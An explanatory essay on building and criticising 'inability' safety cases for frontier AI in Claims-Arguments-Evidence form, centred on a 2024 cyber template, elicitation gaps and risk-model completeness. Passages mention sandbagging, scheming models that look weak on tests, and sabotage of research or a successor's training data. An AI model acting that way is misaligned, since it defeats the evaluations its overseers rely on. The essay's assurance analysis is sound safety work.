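# Arguing that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability: inability claims in Claims-Arguments-Evidence form

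## Assurance cases, the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation and capability testing

An inability claim is a claim that an AI model cannot do a particular thing, such as help an amateur break into a water company's computers, even with no safeguards in place. Developers use such claims to justify releasing a model, and their evidence is usually a set of test tasks that the model failed. It takes several steps of reasoning to get from "it failed these tasks" to "it cannot do this", which also covers attempts that nobody has made. An assurance case is a document, used in older safety-critical industries, that sets out such steps so that an outsider can check them one at a time.

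An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is acceptable safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four components: objectives (what counts as safe enough), arguments, evidence, and a scope that fixes the conditions under which the argument holds. A safety case must argue for an outcome, so it is not enough for a developer to show that it followed a process, such as using the best available testing techniques. The burden of proof lies with the developer, since the reader is meant to presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

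### From nuclear plants to AI models

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Energy, petrochemical and transport firms had until then shown safety by following fixed design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push developers to think through the safety of their own systems, and safety cases spread as the alternative. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* lists cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals, rail and healthcare among the fields that use them. (The institute is the British government body that tests advanced AI, and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.) Despite this wide use, Buhl and colleagues found little empirical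 evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Some critics hold that they give false assurance.

AI researchers took up the idea in 2024. Calls for developers to prove their models safe were already common, but Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) complained in *Safety Cases* that nobody had spelled out what the proof should look like. That year Google DeepMind proposed safety cases for its future systems, Anthropic said that safety-case methods had inspired a revision of its safety policy, and the British institute made them a research programme. Safety cases appealed partly because they let developers choose the methods that suit a particular system, which matters in a field that moves too fast for fixed rules.

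Feakins and colleagues think the AI field has adapted safety cases badly from older industries. In those industries a safety case covers a system from its design until it is scrapped, whereas most AI versions justify a finished model at release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, and that testing is only one step. This objection has less force against an inability argument, because if a model truly cannot do the harmful thing, it matters little how the developer built it. But the argument then depends entirely on the tests.

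### Claims, arguments and evidence

Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE, is a notation for drawing such a case as a diagram. The main alternative, Goal Structuring Notation, serves much the same purpose but has more kinds of element. A small CAE diagram, adapted from an example in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), would contain the following parts, from the top down.

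- **Claim:** "The model is poor at finding vulnerabilities", meaning flaws in software that let an intruder in.
- **Argument step:** a node under the claim, marked "substitution", which connects it to the statement below.
- **Subclaim:** "The model scores below the threshold on a suite of vulnerability-finding tasks."
- **Side-claim:** "The tasks and the test conditions represent real-world work." It hangs off the side of the argument step.
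- **Evidence:** the score report and the records of the individual runs, attached under the subclaim.
- **Defeater:** "The testers chose tasks that they expected the model to fail." It points at the side-claim.

An argument block consists of the argument step, its parent claim, its subclaims and its side-claim. An assumption is a claim that the developer leaves without support. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim or a step may fail. The developer can refute a defeater with further argument and evidence, or knowingly accept it as a residual doubt. Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of CAE developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires the developer to eliminate every residual doubt whose risk is more than negligible (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*).

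In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived five standard types of argument step from a study of how real cases were put together. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) lists those five and a sixth, the exact-defeater block.

| Block | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts that together are said to cover it | "No unacceptable cyber risk" becomes one claim about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks |
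| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another that is equivalent enough | "Poor at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "scores below the threshold on the task suite" |
| Concretion | Gives a vague claim a precise meaning | "Gives no dangerous help" becomes "does not raise a data analyst to the level of a junior security professional" |
| Calculation | Works out a value in the parent claim from values in the subclaims | The failure rate of a system follows from the failure rates of its parts |
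| Evidence incorporation | Attaches a piece of evidence to a claim that states what the evidence is | The run records support "the model solved 2 of 40 tasks" |
| Exact defeater (negation) | Sets a claim against its direct denial, so that refuting the denial supports the claim | Refuting "the model can write a working attack" supports "the model cannot write a working attack" |

Evidence normally enters a case in two steps. The evidence-incorporation block produces what Bloomfield and Rushby call a measured claim, which only records the result. A substitution block above it then produces a useful claim, which states what the result means. In their usual example, from software testing, the measured claim is that the tests exercised a specified share of the program's code. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, which can cause trouble if a fault activates it. The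 side-claim is that the testers took the measurement on the compiled program that runs. If they took it on the source code instead, the measured claim would still be true but would no longer support the useful claim.

Logically, each block is a small deduction. Write S for the side-claim, C for the subclaim and P for the parent claim. The block then reads:

S → (C → P), which is the same as (S and C) → P.

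Where a block has several subclaims, the step fails if any of them is false. If S is false, nothing follows about whether P is true. A model may well be harmless even if the test suite was unrepresentative, but the developer no longer has its reason for claiming so.

S and C play the same part in the formula, so a developer could list the side-claim as an ordinary premise. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the distinction is one of method, but they keep it because the conditions on a step are often the main source of remaining doubt, and a reviewer will look harder at a condition that is stated separately. They also prefer strictly deductive steps and want any other step flagged as inductive, meaning that its premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Hardly anyone would say that an AI model's failure on forty tasks *entails* that it can't do the real thing. The developer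 can make this step deductive by adding a side-claim as strong as "any system able to do the real thing would pass at least some of these tasks", but that side-claim is itself uncertain and needs its own evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby grade numerical confidence separately, after the logic is in order.

### What the international standard asks for

The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 (*Systems and software engineering*, Part 2, 2022), treats an assurance case as a record with three fields: a claim with its supporting argument, a set of evidence items, and a narrative introduction. Each inference must derive its conclusion from listed premises under a stated context. Each evidence item must include its data, scope of applicability, uncertainty and assumptions. A case is incomplete if it has a placeholder where an argument should be. Claims may have expiry dates,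 as in the standard's example of a certificate valid until a given day. An inability claim needs something similar, because users keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

The standard prescribes no notation. An annex compares its terms with those of CAE, Goal Structuring Notation and a third scheme, and a developer may use any of them, or plain text. The standard also sets no requirements on the quality of the contents, so a case can have the right structure and still contain a weak argument. The 2022 text is the second edition and replaced ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), which set minimum requirements for the contents of a case as well as its structure. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the ISO/IEC/IEEE edition of 2022 as current. Part 1, which holds the vocabulary, has a newer edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*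 (2025).

### Capability evaluations

Most of the evidence in an inability case comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Testers cannot ask a model to attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks, which they can run safely and take to represent the real-world capability. The usual proxy in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the tester hides a random string, the flag, inside a target computer system and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Scoring is fast and automatic because it only requires checking whether the model returned the right string. The capability threshold is the level of performance at which the developer considers the capability dangerous.

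Goemans and colleagues distinguish three ways of running such tests. In a fully automated evaluation, the model works alone. In an automated evaluation with human oversight, a person may add hints or adjust the surrounding software, and testers record the least help the model needs to succeed. A human uplift study is a randomised trial that measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help. It addresses misuse most directly, but it is expensive, and volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. Automated tests cover a different route to harm, in which someone with technical skill builds an agent around the model that can do more than the person could by chatting with it.

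The software for such an agent, called scaffolding, gives the model tools such as a web browser, a memory, and a loop in which it can act, see the result and act again. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples or rewards. Both can greatly raise a model's score on a task, so a test of the bare model may understate what users will get from it. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues regarded supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations of the task done correctly, as the gold standard for inability arguments. If a model still fails after this training, that is strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least by the methods demonstrated.

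### Inability, control and trustworthiness

An inability argument concludes that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every safeguard removed. A control argument concludes that it could not cause the harm given the safeguards around it, such as monitoring or restricted access. A trustworthiness argument concludes that the system could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. Clymer and colleagues add a fourth kind, deference, which relies on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned trust. They expect developers to use the four in that order as models grow more capable.

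Clymer and colleagues break the inability argument into six premises: (1) a red team, people who take the attacker's side, has identified the strategies by which users or the system itself could cause the unacceptable outcome; (2) the red team has designed proxy tasks, and a system that cannot do them cannot carry out the strategies; (3) the system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning; (4) fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities; (5) the system will remain unable throughout deployment, even as it learns or people modify it; and (6) the red team is nearly as good at finding strategies as the users will be. The last premise is hard to defend, since a red team is unlikely to find the best possible scaffolding for a task. Clymer and colleagues suggest arguing either that later improvements in scaffolding will be small, or that the developer can watch for them and reassess.

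Inability claims are still used once a model becomes dangerous. A control argument makes a narrower one, that users and systems are unable to get past the safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute, a developer who relies on safeguards against malicious users must still argue that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. The institute also thinks that confidence in a plain inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because small errors in the tasks, the threshold or the testing can then change the conclusion.

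### The 2024 cyber inability template

The most detailed public attempt to write an inability argument in CAE is the template by Goemans and colleagues. Three of its seven authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and four at what was then the AI Safety Institute. They judged that developers at the time were largely relying on inability to show that their models were safe, often without stating the argument. The template sets out such an argument for a hypothetical system, covering only offensive cyber capabilities, to inform a decision about deployment. Goemans and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say that some of its claims could turn out false, which would invalidate the conclusion.

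The argument runs from an objective, through risk models and proxy tasks, to evaluation results. The objective is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues keep this qualitative because, they argue, nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI. Buhl and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, had used a number in an earlier illustrative sketch: less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. The contrast shows that a top-level claim can be much more precise than any current test could support.

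A risk model combines a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. The template orders threat actors in seven tiers, from a novice without technical skills to a well-resourced nation state, and defines uplift as help that lets an actor perform at the level of a higher tier. In its worked example, a "technical non-expert", for instance a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks, tries to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure such as energy or water supply. The claim is that the system cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Developers need to examine at least the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones.

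Two suites of capture-the-flag challenges then serve as proxies for the risk model, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The thresholds come from estimates, ideally based on experiments, of how each tier of actor would score without the AI system's help. In the last stage, the testers run the system on the suites in one or more set-ups and report that it scored below the threshold. The developer must also show that the testers drew out the system's abilities as fully as the risk model requires and that the system was not sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

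Letters and numbers identify the nodes, with C for claims, A for argument steps, E for evidence and D for defeaters. An "x" in place of the last digit marks a side-claim. For example, C4.x is the claim that the chosen tasks and thresholds are adequate. Every claim is either true or false, with no degrees of confidence. The authors list this simplification as something for later work to fix.

Feakins and colleagues single out claim C2.2, that the system poses no risk of novel kinds of cyberattack, for criticism because it rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The evidence consists of plans for monitoring, for revising the case and for emergency shutdown. These plans support the measured claim that the developer will be watching and has a procedure for reacting. Moving from there to the useful claim that there is no risk would need a side-claim that harm from a new kind of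 attack arrives slowly enough for someone to notice and stop it. Goemans and colleagues record the opposite possibility as defeater D2.1 but leave it unanswered.

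## What the claim "the model cannot do X" asserts

Claim C2.1 of the 2024 template, which deals with conventional cyberattacks, is that the system would not uplift threat actors "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards" (wording from Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*). The word "any" makes the claim universal. It covers every person in a class of actors, every way they could use the model with the money, time and skill they have, and the whole period for which the developer makes the claim.

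Let U be the set of all permitted uses, meaning everything that someone in the class could do with the model, within their budget, during the period. A use includes the prompts, the number of attempts, the scaffolding and any fine-tuning. Let s(u) be the average score that use u would get on the test tasks, and let τ be the capability threshold. The claim is then:

s(u) < τ for every u in U, which is the same as: the maximum of s(u) over U < τ.

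Testers can only try some of these uses. Call that smaller set T. Since T is part of U,

maximum of s(u) over T ≤ maximum of s(u) over U.

A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability at the test tasks, because trying more ways of using the model can raise the highest score found but never lower it. The score may overstate real-world ability, because the model could have memorised the answers during training.

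One use that reaches the threshold refutes the claim, but no number of failures proves it, because the next use might succeed. If the threshold is an average score, a single solved task does not refute the claim, although it would refute "the model cannot solve this task". Clymer and colleagues note that a developer can easily show that a model has a capability by demonstrating it, whereas a model that fails may have abilities that the testers did not bring out.

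A test score can serve as an upper bound only if the testers use methods stronger than any available to the actors in question, so that T reaches beyond U. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on expert demonstrations probably gets more out of it than a data analyst with $1,000 would. It has no such advantage over a nation state, which, as Goemans and colleagues point out, may have private collections of software vulnerabilities to train on. The same test can therefore support an inability claim about amateurs without supporting one about intelligence agencies.

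### From the measured score to the threshold

Usually the testers' methods are not clearly stronger than the users', and the developer has to estimate how far the best achievable score lies above the measured one. Five quantities are involved:

- s0, the score that the testers measured with their best method
- s1, the average that this method would get over unlimited runs
- s2, the best average that any permitted use could get at release
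- s3, the best average that any permitted use could get by the end of the period
- s4, the same as s3, but for a successor model that the developer wants the argument to cover

The following equation always holds, because the terms cancel:

s4 = s0 + (s1 − s0) + (s2 − s1) + (s3 − s2) + (s4 − s3).

The four brackets are the sampling error, the elicitation gap, the later gains and the step to a new model. Nobody knows their exact values, but the developer can argue that each is no larger than some allowance. The claim then follows if

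measured score + allowances for sampling error, elicitation gap, later gains and new model < threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 40% and the model scored 12%. The developer allows 8 points for sampling error, 10 for the elicitation gap and 7 for later gains. The total is 37%, so the developer can claim inability for this model until the end of the period. If a successor might score 10 points higher, the total is 47%, and the developer needs new tests before claiming inability for it.

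Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, accept either of two arguments about the elicitation gap. (Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.) One is that the testers have brought performance close to the model's ceiling, so the allowance for the gap is small. The other is an extrapolation to the ceiling, for instance from past improvements in elicitation.

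A developer can also apply the allowance to the threshold, since lowering the threshold by 10 points has the same effect as adding 10 points to the score. Goemans and colleagues do this when they propose "sufficiently conservative" thresholds to address two problems: some users keep their elicitation improvements secret, and nation states have better training data. A single margin has to cover both problems together, and the template gives no size for it.

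If a model fails every task, testers can't tell whether it nearly succeeded or came nowhere close. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and on its component parts. The margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can do and the dangerous task.

The developer must also be confident in all the allowances at once. If it has 95% confidence in each of four allowances, the chance that at least one is too small could be as high as 20%. Barrett and colleagues met the same problem in a fragment of the cyber template with seven components. To have 95% confidence in the fragment's overall claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, which they thought would be very hard to achieve. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend such calculations for general use because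 the results are so conservative. The claim may still hold if one allowance is too small, since a generous allowance for later gains can make up for a small one for the elicitation gap.

### The scale matters

The equation holds on any scale, but developers usually have to estimate the allowances from other models or tasks. An estimate may carry over on one scale but not on another. Suppose better scaffolding raised an older model's score from 40% to 60%, and the new model scores 2%. The table shows three ways to apply the older model's gain to the new model.

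| How the gain carries over | Calculation | New model's score with better scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of points | 2% + 20 points | 22% |
| Same ratio of scores | 2% × 1.5 | 3% |
| Same ratio of odds (successes to failures) | odds of 2 to 98, multiplied by 2.25 | about 4.4% |

With a threshold of 10%, the model fails on the first row and passes on the other two. Adding points also gives impossible scores near the top of the scale, where a model at 90% would reach 110%. Multiplying the odds avoids this, but a measured score of zero stays at zero whatever the multiplier, so the developer has to add the allowance for sampling error before converting to odds. No scale is correct in general, so a developer who adds allowances should have data from several models that show gains of about the same size on the chosen scale.

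### What different wordings commit a developer to

Developers word their claims about inability in several ways, and some of the wordings hardly go beyond the test results.

| Wording | What the developer has to defend | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot do X, even without safeguards" | Every permitted use stays below the threshold for the whole period | One permitted use that reaches the threshold |
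| "The model could not do X even if it were misaligned" | The same, with the model itself among the actors | As above, or a strategy of the model's own that the testers missed |
| "The model does not exceed baseline B" | The best permitted use scores no higher than a named group or tool, and the testers measured B correctly | A permitted use that beats B, or a serious error in B |
| "The model did not score higher than B in our tests" | The test records | An error in the records |
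| "We found no evidence that the model can do X" | The testers' account of what they found | Evidence that they already had and overlooked |

Only the first three wordings are inability claims, and all three need the allowances. "Did not score higher than" is what Bloomfield and Rushby call a measured claim, and it stays true even if a user finds a far better method the next day. Goemans and colleagues put such claims near the bottom of their diagram, directly above the evidence, and reserve "cannot uplift" for the upper levels. A press release that makes the measured claim can mislead readers who take it to mean "cannot uplift". "We found no evidence" is weaker still, because it would be true even if the testers had looked for only ten minutes. A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a capability is not claiming inability.

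Adding "even if it were misaligned" to the claim makes the model itself the adversary. In what Balesni and colleagues call a harm inability argument, the system could not cause catastrophic harm even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it. Google DeepMind has argued a claim of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers can no longer assume that the model did its best, since a scheming model would have reason to look weak. The claim also has to cover the time before public release, because Balesni and colleagues describe scenarios in which a model sabotages research or tampers with its successor's training data inside the company.

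The developer can also choose how strong a claim to make. Barrett and colleagues compare "the system does not pose any cyber risk" with "the probability of harm above a stated sum is no more than Z%". A developer can usually be more confident in the weaker claim, and how safe a reader should think the system is depends on both the claim and the confidence. They illustrate the difference between claim and confidence with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been right 95% of the time. The claim is "sun", and the 95% describes how reliable the forecaster is. A safety case can contain both probabilities of harm and levels of confidence, so "5%" could be either the risk that the developer claims or the developer's doubt about the claim.

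### Making a vague claim testable

Take the claim "The model cannot help people carry out cyberattacks". It doesn't specify which people, how much they can spend, how much help counts or for how long the claim holds. Almost any model refutes it on a literal reading, since it can explain what a password is. A testable version, which borrows the template's data analyst and otherwise uses invented figures, might read:

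> Between 1 March and 31 August, no one with a data analyst's skills, $1,000 and four weeks can use version 1.0 of the model, without its safeguards, to average at least 30% on the vulnerability-finding suite. Cybersecurity apprentices averaged 30% on the suite using only internet search.

The actor is the data analyst, the budget is $1,000 and four weeks, the threshold is 30%, and the window runs for six months, so an outsider can tell what would refute the claim. An analyst who spends $800 and three weeks on fine-tuning and then averages 35% has refuted it, but a security firm that spends $50,000 to get the same score is outside the claim's scope.

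The set of permitted uses can grow even though the budget stays the same. If a skilled programmer publishes a free agent built around the model in May, the analyst can use it from then on without exceeding the $1,000 budget. Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators watch public leaderboards and software repositories for such improvements.

A time window also makes it easier to meet the standard for assurance cases in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022). The justification must be indefeasible, meaning so thorough that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. An inability claim with no end date could hardly meet this standard, but a developer has at least some chance of bounding how much users' methods will improve over six months.

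The testable version is much narrower than the vague one. It covers finding vulnerabilities but not exploiting them, and only one kind of actor. Linking the suite to attacks on real power grids or water companies requires a separate argument. The testable version also does not cover the number of attacks. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of uplift covers skill but not the possibility that AI lets attackers strike more often or on a larger scale.

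### Arguing against the opposite claim

A developer can also approach the claim from the other side, with the exact-defeater or negation block. The defeater here is the positive claim, "some permitted use of the model reaches the threshold", and the developer has to refute it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out how this works. A claim can be true, false or unsupported, and the value of the inability claim depends on the value of the positive claim:

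- If the positive claim is false, the inability claim is true.
- If the positive claim is true, the inability claim is false.
- If the positive claim is unsupported, the inability claim is unsupported too.

The last rule prevents a common mistake, the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Suppose a developer reasons that if the model passes the suite, it can do X, and the model then fails. The failure only removes one reason to believe that the model can do X, so it doesn't support the claim that the model cannot. Neither claim is supported, and the developer can accurately say, "We found no evidence that the model can do X."

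To show that the positive claim is false, the developer needs evidence against it, which Bloomfield and colleagues call counter-evidence. The model's failures must be much less likely if it can do X than if it cannot, a comparison statisticians express as a likelihood ratio. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires more generally that evidence distinguish a claim from its negation. In the cyber template, side-claim C4.x covers this requirement by addressing whether the tasks and thresholds are adequate.

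Another way to refute the positive claim is to list all the ways it could be true and rule them out one by one. Bloomfield and colleagues trace this method to Francis Bacon in 1620, and safety engineers now call it eliminative argumentation. For an inability claim, the list might include clever prompting, scaffolding, fine-tuning and combinations of these. The positive claim is true if *any* item on the list works, so the developer has to refute every item and show that the list is complete. Showing completeness is the hard part, and it poses the same difficulty as testing T when the claim is about U.

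The negation block therefore adds no evidence. In classical logic, denying the denial of a claim just gives back the claim, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn against stacking defeaters in this way. The block is still useful because somebody has to state precisely what success by the model would look like and then look for it, which helps counter the developer's wish to find nothing. Clymer and colleagues suggest going further by having reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case, which in effect puts the AI system on trial. Barrett and colleagues likewise want people from outside the company to attack the argument with the explicit goal of finding flaws.

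*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of objection that critics of an inability claim can raise. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a video of a data analyst using the model to break into a test network. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that the testers never gave the model a web browser. Critics will mostly have undercutting defeaters, since a good rebutting defeater would be enough to refute the claim.

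### Arguments from ignorance

Logicians call the step from "nobody has shown that it can" to "it cannot" an argument from ignorance, and they have traditionally classed it as a fallacy. Walton, in *Arguments from Ignorance*, contends that it is a common and often legitimate form of reasoning. His examples of its misuse include the Salem witch trials and the McCarthy hearings. According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), he regards it as sound when a chemist relies on a negative test result or a historian on the absence of any mention in the sources. Their conclusions also rest on positive knowledge that there would have been some sign if the thing had been so. This condition, that people would know p if it were true, is usually called epistemic closure.

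An inability claim rests on the assumption that if some permitted use reached the threshold, the testers would have found it. This is rarely certain, only more or less probable. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks it 50% likely that a dangerous use exists, and the testers search and find none. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such a use, the reviewer's estimate should fall to about 9%. With a 50% chance it should fall to 33%, and with a 10% chance only to 47%. So the developer has to justify the quality of the search, not just report that it found nothing. A new agent design might improve the search, while another thousand runs with the same prompt would hardly improve it.

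Some philosophers think that closure does not explain every convincing argument from ignorance. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, raises problems for both Walton's account and the idea of closure, and treats the argument as presumptive, so that its conclusion stands until someone gives a good reason against it. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* presents cases in which arguments from ignorance seem convincing although closure need not hold. The burden of proof in a safety case looks like one of these, since the reviewer presumes a system unsafe without assuming that someone would already have proved every safe system safe. The presumption has a practical basis, since releasing a dangerous model by mistake is usually worse than delaying a harmless one.

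## From an unacceptable harm to a list of capabilities

A model can be unsafe to release even if a data analyst cannot use it to find vulnerabilities, because other people might use it to do other kinds of harm. The upper part of the cyber template is meant to address this. It starts from the objective that the system poses no unacceptable risk, which mentions no capability, and splits it in three successive steps into claims about particular people and attacks. Each split is a decomposition, so it needs a side-claim that the parts cover the whole. If a part is missing, every claim in the diagram can be true while the system is dangerous.

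| Split | Parts | Side-claim | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0: overall risk | C1.1 on cyber risk, plus claims on other domains such as loss of control | C1.x: the list includes every major domain, and the risks are acceptable when taken together | Suggested only: assessments by third parties, including governments, and standard hazard analyses |
| A1: cyber risk | C2.1 on conventional attacks and C2.2 on novel ones | C2.x: conventional and novel attacks cover everything that could make the risk unacceptable | None, since the authors regard it as "logically true" |
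| A2: conventional attacks | C3.1 to C3.n, one for each risk model | C3.x: the developer chose the right risk models | E3.1: risk modelling by authoritative third parties, or outside checks on the developer's own |

Goemans and colleagues treat the whole A0 step as outside the scope of their argument and include it to show where a cyber case would fit. They also take the acceptable level of risk as given. Someone has to set that level beforehand, taking the system's benefits into account, so benefits do not appear in the argument.

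### Conventional and novel attacks

Separating conventional from novel attacks is useful in practice because people have seen conventional attacks, so a developer can list the important ones and test whether the system helps with them. The developer can't do the same for methods that nobody has thought of yet. Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for C2.x because they consider the two kinds of attack opposites.

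Some attacks are neither conventional nor novel as these terms are defined. A conventional attack uses techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed". A novel attack is a potential future attack that uses speculative AI capabilities for currently unknown methods. A technique that security researchers have demonstrated in a laboratory but no criminal has used fits neither definition, because the method is known but nobody observes it in practice. A new method that a person invents without any speculative AI capability also fits neither.

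An easy repair is to define "novel" as "not conventional", so that every attack is one or the other and C2.x needs no evidence. But a definition like this would make any list complete. A developer who had looked only at phishing could divide cyber risk into "phishing" and "everything else". The definition moves all the difficulty into C2.2, which becomes the claim that no attack outside the known techniques poses an unacceptable risk. Testers cannot establish this, because they would have to know a method before they could build a proxy task for it.

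A developer could still argue indirectly that a system too weak for known attacks is unlikely to invent unknown ones. Goemans and colleagues rely instead on plans to monitor the system and withdraw it if necessary, and they concede in defeater D2.2 that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Supported this way, C2.2 depends on what the developer will do, so it is no longer an inability claim, even though the case as a whole is called an inability argument.

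Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, see this as part of a general shift "from completeness to adaptability". They argue that an AI safety case is credible because its owners can revise and revalidate it, and that it need not be exhaustive at the start. That seems right as a description of what developers can achieve, but it suits models that anyone can download less well, because the developer cannot take them back. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for more foresight in the risk modelling for such models.

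### The list of risk models

Under C2.1 the template has one claim for each risk model, and whether the list of risk models is complete is an empirical question. Besides the seven tiers of threat actor, Goemans and colleagues give three examples of ways to do harm: discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to the victim) and malware development. They also distinguish three kinds of target: soft targets, critical infrastructure and hardened critical infrastructure. This gives at least 7 × 3 × 3 = 63 combinations, because the list of ways to do harm ends with "etc."

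The evidence for C3.x is that experts outside the company produced or checked the list. For their own illustration, Goemans and colleagues relied mainly on a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues about protecting AI models from theft, together with advice from the British institute. Defeater D3.1 is that governments may keep some methods of attack secret, and the suggested remedy is to work with national cybersecurity authorities. An official might be able to tell a developer that its list has a gap without saying what it is. This would help, although the developer would know that C3.x is false without knowing how to fix the list.

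Nine of the 63 combinations also pass by definition. They concern well-resourced nation states, which are already in the top tier, so no system can uplift them to a higher one. These claims therefore give no information about a system's safety.

Goemans and colleagues describe uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete as "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases of this kind, and they do not claim to have solved it.

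### Adding up acceptable risks

Even a complete list does not yield the objective if the developer shows only that each risk on it is acceptable. The numerical limit that Buhl and colleagues put on the yearly chance of a catastrophe makes the problem easy to see. Let p₁, p₂, … pₙ be the yearly probabilities of such an event through each of n risk models. Then

probability of at least one event ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

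Suppose there are 20 risk models and each carries half the permitted probability. Each is acceptable alone, but the total could be as high as ten times the limit. To rule this out, the developer would have to divide the limit among the risk models and show that each stays within its share. A qualitative objective can't be divided this way, so somebody has to judge the total separately. C1.x includes this judgement for the risk domains. The same problem arises lower down, for the risk models within cyber, but there Goemans and colleagues presume in a footnote that acceptable risks add up to an acceptable one.

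Inability claims have this problem too, because "cannot uplift" allows some help, as long as nobody reaches the next tier, and that help can add up. If 10,000 people a year attempt a certain attack and 1% succeed, there are 100 successful attacks a year. A model that raises the success rate to 1.2% while leaving everyone in the same tier causes 20 more. All the claims from C3.1 onwards could be true of this model.

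Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that safety is a property of a whole system, so analysts cannot assess the parts in isolation and add up the results. The inequality above holds even if the risks depend on one another, but it covers only the listed scenarios. An attacker may combine two of them, for instance by phishing for a password and then exploiting a flaw inside the network. An AI system that scores below the threshold on each skill might still give enough help with the combined attack.

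### Starting with the easiest risk models

Nobody will test all 63 combinations. Goemans and colleagues ask for tests of at least the easiest ones, meaning those that need the least sophisticated capabilities, but they offer no evidence that a model that fails these tests would also fail the harder ones.

The step is valid if capabilities are nested. Write E(r) for "the system enables risk model r". The side-claim it needs is:

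for every untested risk model r, there is a tested risk model t such that E(r) → E(t).

If E(t) is false for every tested model, E(r) must then be false for every untested one. This is often a reasonable assumption for people, since someone who can write a new exploit can nearly always run an old one. It is less clear whether it holds for AI systems. As Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover a model's capabilities after training rather than designing them one by one, so there is no specification of which abilities come with which.

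A simple calculation shows how a system could fail the easy task and succeed at the hard one. Suppose the easy task is to work through a poorly protected network, which a patient beginner could do with a manual, and that it takes 40 correct actions in a row. A model that gets each action right 95% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, finishes with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The hard task is to spot a subtle flaw in a page of code. Few professionals could do it, but it takes a single judgement, and the model is right 40% of the time. With a threshold of 20% on both tasks, the developer tests the easy one, records a failure and wrongly concludes that the model would fail the hard one too. (The figures are invented. The point is that "easy" here means easy for people, and people and models may find different things difficult.)

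The assumption can also fail because of the person using the model. Harder risk models involve more skilled actors, who can do more of the work themselves. The model in the example would be of little use to a data analyst, who needs it to do everything, but a security professional could do the 40 steps without help and use it only to find the flaw. So even if the claim is true for the non-expert, it may be false for the professional.

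Testing the easy risk models first is still sensible, because if the system enables one of them, the inability claim fails and no more tests are needed. If the system enables none of them, the developer has a much weaker reason to stop testing. To stop there, it would need results from comparable models showing that success on the harder tasks has always come with success on the easier ones. Otherwise it has to test some of the hard steps directly. Touzet and colleagues describe a method that would help, from Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who took representative attack scenarios, identified the steps that most hold attackers back, and measured how far AI reduces the cost of those steps. A model that doesn't reduce the cost of any of them is unlikely to enable the attack, whatever else it can do.

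### Arguing only towards safety

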